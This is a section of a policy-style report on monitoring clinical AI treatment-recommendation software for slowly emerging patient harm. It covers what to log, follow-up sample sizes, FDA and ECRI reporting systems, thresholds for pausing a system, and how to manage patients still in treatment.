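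Longer disclosures are not always safer, because a reader can miss a running total among twenty other figures as easily as an alert among twenty other alerts. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA now puts much more emphasis on usability and on avoiding information overload.

These arguments are strongest for tools whose mistakes show up quickly and can be reversed. If an insulin program gives bad advice, low blood sugar may reveal the fault the same day, and the company can correct it. If an injury is slow to appear and irreversible, thousands of patients may complete treatment before anyone sees the first case. The estimate of five injuries prevented for each one caused may also come from a study that ended too soon to count the slow injuries.

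A modest disclosure rule could address much of this without sending every program through full device review. FDA already requires makers of insulin adjustment software to state how much glucose history the software needs. Regulators could require everyone who sells treatment recommendation software to state how much patient history it needs, including past doses, and how long the supporting studies followed patients. A hospital choosing a chemotherapy program would then know before buying it whether the program counts earlier anthracycline doses and whether its studies followed patients for longer than six months.

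## Watching for late harm after release

Sellers will seldom have followed patients for years, even if they disclose how long their studies lasted. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counts only three devices evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Most evidence about late harm will therefore come from patients treated after release, so a hospital has to decide what to record before the first of them starts treatment.

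### What to record

For each recommendation, the system's log should contain:

| Entry | What it lets an investigator find out later |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, its time and any alternatives shown | Whether the dose came from the software or the doctor |
| Inputs, with their age and any gaps | Whether the system had the earlier doses |
| The doctor's decision and reason | Which advice doctors distrusted, and why |
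| The dose the patient actually received | The true exposure |
| Running exposure before and after the dose | How close the patient was to a limit |
| Model version and the hospital's own settings | Which software gave the advice |

The log should record the amounts recommended and given, not just whether the doctor followed the advice, because a doctor who gives 600 ml when the system recommends a litre has followed it only in part. The log should also include rejected advice. If the system recommends a tenth dose of doxorubicin and the doctor refuses, that is a warning about the system even though nobody was hurt.

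For each row of the harm table, the hospital should also choose a sign that appears before the injury. Exposure usually changes first. If patients typically stopped at 240 mg of doxorubicin per square metre before release and now reach 300, a pharmacist can see the change 12 weeks after the first patients start, long before heart failure is likely. Other useful signs are worsening heart scans, falling kidney function, patients leaving intensive care while still on a vasopressor, and a rise in the share of patients whose earlier doses are missing from the record.

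Normal readings on these signs do not show that a system is safe. In the CAST heart rhythm trial, milder problems were equally common in both groups, but more patients died in the group given the drugs. A hospital therefore has to count deaths and serious injuries as well.

Many late harms happen after discharge, outside the hospital that treated the patient. To find them, the hospital can match its patients against death registers, insurance claims and other hospitals' records, and contact patients directly on fixed dates. Denmark's personal identity number makes this matching fairly easy. In the United States, a hospital can lose track of a patient who changes insurer.

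Patients who cannot be traced should count as unknown, not as uninjured. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 people, traces 800 and finds that 12 of them were injured, a risk of 1.5%. If 10% of the other 200 were also injured, the true risk is 32 in 1,000, or 3.2%.

### How many patients, and for how long

If each patient has a risk p of injury, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

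p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without an injury, each followed for as long as the injury could take to appear. The table assumes an injury that takes a year to appear, 50 new patients a month at each hospital, and a new model version every quarter.

| Hospitals | Time until 3,000 patients have a year's follow-up | Patients who start on each version | Risk still possible after no injuries on one version |
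|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 150 | 2% |
| 10 | 18 months | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 15 months | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single hospital can hardly ever clear a version of its own software, so developers need to pool results across hospitals.

The updates also delay the warning. A patient who starts treatment on the day version 1 is released falls ill a year later, when version 5 comes out, so the first sign of harm concerns software four releases old. By then, 6,000 people at ten hospitals will have started treatment. If every version has the same fault and it injures 1 patient in 200, about 30 of them will be injured, or fewer if stopping treatment early can still prevent some injuries.

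A developer can pool follow-up data from patients treated under different versions of a model if the versions recommend similar treatment. One way to check is to run both versions on the same recorded courses of treatment and compare the total doses they recommend. If the new version recommends noticeably higher totals, its follow-up has to start over. Developers have good reason to update the dose-setting parts of a model less often than the rest, but they should not wait for the next scheduled release to fix a known fault.

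The 3/n rule suits injuries that hardly ever happen without the system. If an injury also has other common causes, the hospital needs a comparison group and many more patients. If 1 patient in 1,000 would be injured anyway and the system doubles that risk, a study needs about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### Working out what caused an injury

When an injury does appear, it may not be the result of any single decision. In the septic shock example, the log would record three litres of fluid and three approvals. There is no good way to say which litre put the woman on a ventilator, because leaving out any one of them might have kept her off it.

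Investigators should compare whole courses of treatment, counting injuries among everyone who started under the system and everyone who started under usual care. If several versions of the system advised the same patient, investigators should not divide the blame by the number of doses each version recommended, because a version that recommended only the last 60 mg may be the one that failed to apply the cumulative dose limit.

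The disease and ordinary ageing also cause injuries, as the heart failure among the matched neighbours in the Minnesota study showed. Even if a hospital knows the normal rate exactly, the count will vary by chance. Among 1,000 patients with a usual risk of 5%, anywhere from about 37 to 63 injuries would be unremarkable, so a count of 60 would be weak evidence that the treatment caused harm.

Comparing patients before and after release costs little, but any difference could be due to a new drug or a change in admissions. A hospital group can get better evidence by introducing the system ward by ward in random order and comparing wards that have it with wards that don't yet. To detect a harm that takes a year to appear, the gap between the first and last wards has to be longer than a year.

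The hardest problem is that the system changes the records used to judge it. If doctors follow a sepsis system as closely as doctors in the iNCDSS trial followed that system's insulin advice, only about 10 of every 1,000 patients for whom it recommends fluid will get anything else, and those 10 will probably be unusual. The records will then contain almost no evidence about other treatments for these patients. A model retrained on those records learns mainly from treatments it recommended, and its agreement with doctors looks better each year whether or not patients benefit.

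The system can also change how patients are monitored. If it recommends fewer heart scans, the hospital will find less heart damage even if just as much occurs. Scans for safety monitoring should therefore follow a fixed schedule that the system cannot alter. The developer should keep records from before release separate and label later ones with the version of the system that influenced them. Where two treatments are both reasonable, randomly assigning some consenting patients to one or the other would allow the developer to keep comparing them.

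### What reports to FDA show

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which has kept device reports in its MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Microbe identification systems and blood sugar meters accounted for 594 of those reports. The paper attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but this is inconsistent with its own breakdown, in which the four largest product types account for 82%.

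The reports are of little use for tracing a late injury. Of these reports, 32% omitted the date of the event, and all omitted the location. About 91% described malfunctions. Only two described deaths, and neither linked the death to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later had severe chest pain, and the company traced the error to a human analyst.

MAUDE can catch a fault that someone notices and connects to a device, such as a monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts. It doesn't record how many people used each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. It also misses faults that are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 people when only 30 have it, where no single prediction is clearly a malfunction. MAUDE would likewise miss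 a dosing system that raised the rate of heart failure from 2% to 4%, because any one case might have happened anyway.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. A system updated quarterly would be five versions on by then. They found no problem reports for 826 of the devices in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries, yet 22 of these were recalled. That is about half of all the recalls, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe.

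The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study that counted 182 recalls of 60 devices, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic and measurement errors were the most common cause. Such errors can show up on the day they happen, so the figures are little help in estimating how long a slowly developing injury would take to prompt a recall.

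In March 2026, FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time and is replacing the agency's separate databases. FDA planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the duty to report has not changed and that entries may still be inaccurate or unverified. Faster publication helps only after someone has connected an injury to the software and reported it.

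### Newer attempts to monitor AI

In its 2025 *Request For Public Comment*, the FDA asked how hospitals and companies measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what period they cover, which data they use and what triggers a closer look. These are the right questions for late harm, but the document is neither draft nor final guidance, so it imposes no obligations. It emphasizes drift, a decline in performance as patients or practice change. Monitoring for drift could miss a system that has recommended one dose too many since its first day, because its performance has not declined.

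Replies disagreed about how much new oversight to add. Device companies and their trade associations wanted FDA to rely on its current quality-system rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The American Hospital Association asked FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and warned about the cost to rural hospitals, 24x7 reports. Focusing on risk is sensible if the risk ranking includes slow injuries as well as urgent ones. FDA asked about monitoring again in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices.

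ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates medical safety problems, runs a voluntary, confidential reporting network, which it extended to AI errors in August 2026. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. Because the network accepts near misses and covers AI tools as well as devices, ECRI could learn of a missing lifetime dose that a pharmacist caught in time, even in software exempt from FDA's rules.

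Like MAUDE, though, it depends on someone suspecting the software. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly safety and quality managers, 31% had seen an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading in the past year, and 35% were not sure whether they had. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and selective to give a national rate, but the share who were unsure is a bad sign for voluntary reporting.

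ECRI (2026) has won an FDA contract to follow AI devices across hospitals, which may fill part of the gap. According to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, the project will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and analyse over 12 months of data. This could provide the missing count of users, but for an injury that takes a year to appear, 12 months of data would contain only the earliest cases.

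### When to pause a system

Some faults justify pausing the system after a single case, without statistical evidence. Examples include a recommendation above a fixed lifetime limit and a missing total that the system has read as zero. If follow-up breaks down, the hospital should not start new patients, because it can no longer tell whether they come to harm.

For injuries that also occur under usual care, the hospital should set a threshold before release for the number that would lead it to halt the system. Suppose 400 patients have completed a year of follow-up and two injuries would be expected under usual care. The table shows how often the hospital would halt a harmless system, and one that triples the risk, at different thresholds.

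| Pause at | Harmless system paused | System that triples the risk paused |
|---|---|---|
| 4 injuries | 14% | 85% |
| 5 injuries | 5% | 71% |
| 6 injuries | 2% | 55% |

Reviewers using the usual scientific standard of 5% would miss the dangerous system more than a quarter of the time. If the injury is irreversible and usual care is reasonably good, a threshold of four is better, since a false alarm only puts patients on ordinary treatment for some weeks. The case for four is weaker if the system is preventing many other injuries, because a false alarm would interrupt that protection. Repeated reviews will also produce more false alarms than the table shows.

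Someone also needs the authority to act when the threshold is crossed. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes between the authority to override the system immediately, to suspend it across a unit and to restart it. The bedside clinician needs to be able to override it at any hour. The decision to restart it is best left to people who did not choose or build the product.

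Developers also have a part in watching for late harm, because two injuries at each of five hospitals may look like bad luck until the data are pooled. In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) reports the American Medical Association's argument that doctors, developers and health organisations each have a responsibility for preventing harm. A contract should require the developer to warn every hospital using the affected version, including those with no injuries yet.

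### Patients in the middle of treatment

Patients are still on their treatment when the software is switched off, and stopping the drugs abruptly can be dangerous. A patient on a vasopressor still needs it, and a patient whose warfarin dose the system raised during rifampicin treatment still needs extra clotting tests. The hospital should first stop putting new patients on the system, then give the responsible doctors a list of every patient already on it, with each patient's exposure so far, next planned dose and tests due.

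Doctors should first see the patients with the least time or allowance left. In a paused chemotherapy program, someone who has had 480 mg of doxorubicin per square metre and is due another 60 tomorrow needs a decision today. Someone who has had 120 can probably continue under an ordinary protocol, provided that their total dose is transferred to it. The total must also be transferred when returning to the previous version of the software, because a version that starts its count at zero would add a second fault.

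Before the system goes back into use, the developer should run the injured patients' treatment records through the corrected version and check that its advice changes at the right point. The hospital can then begin with new patients, so that each patient's whole course of treatment is guided by one version.

A hospital can easily forget patients who have finished treatment, because the system no longer advises on them. Yet they may benefit most from a call, since early treatment can often partly reverse damage such as that caused by anthracyclines. The hospital should tell these patients about the fault, arrange heart scans or other tests, and keep following them until the delay in the harm table has passed, even if it never uses the software again.
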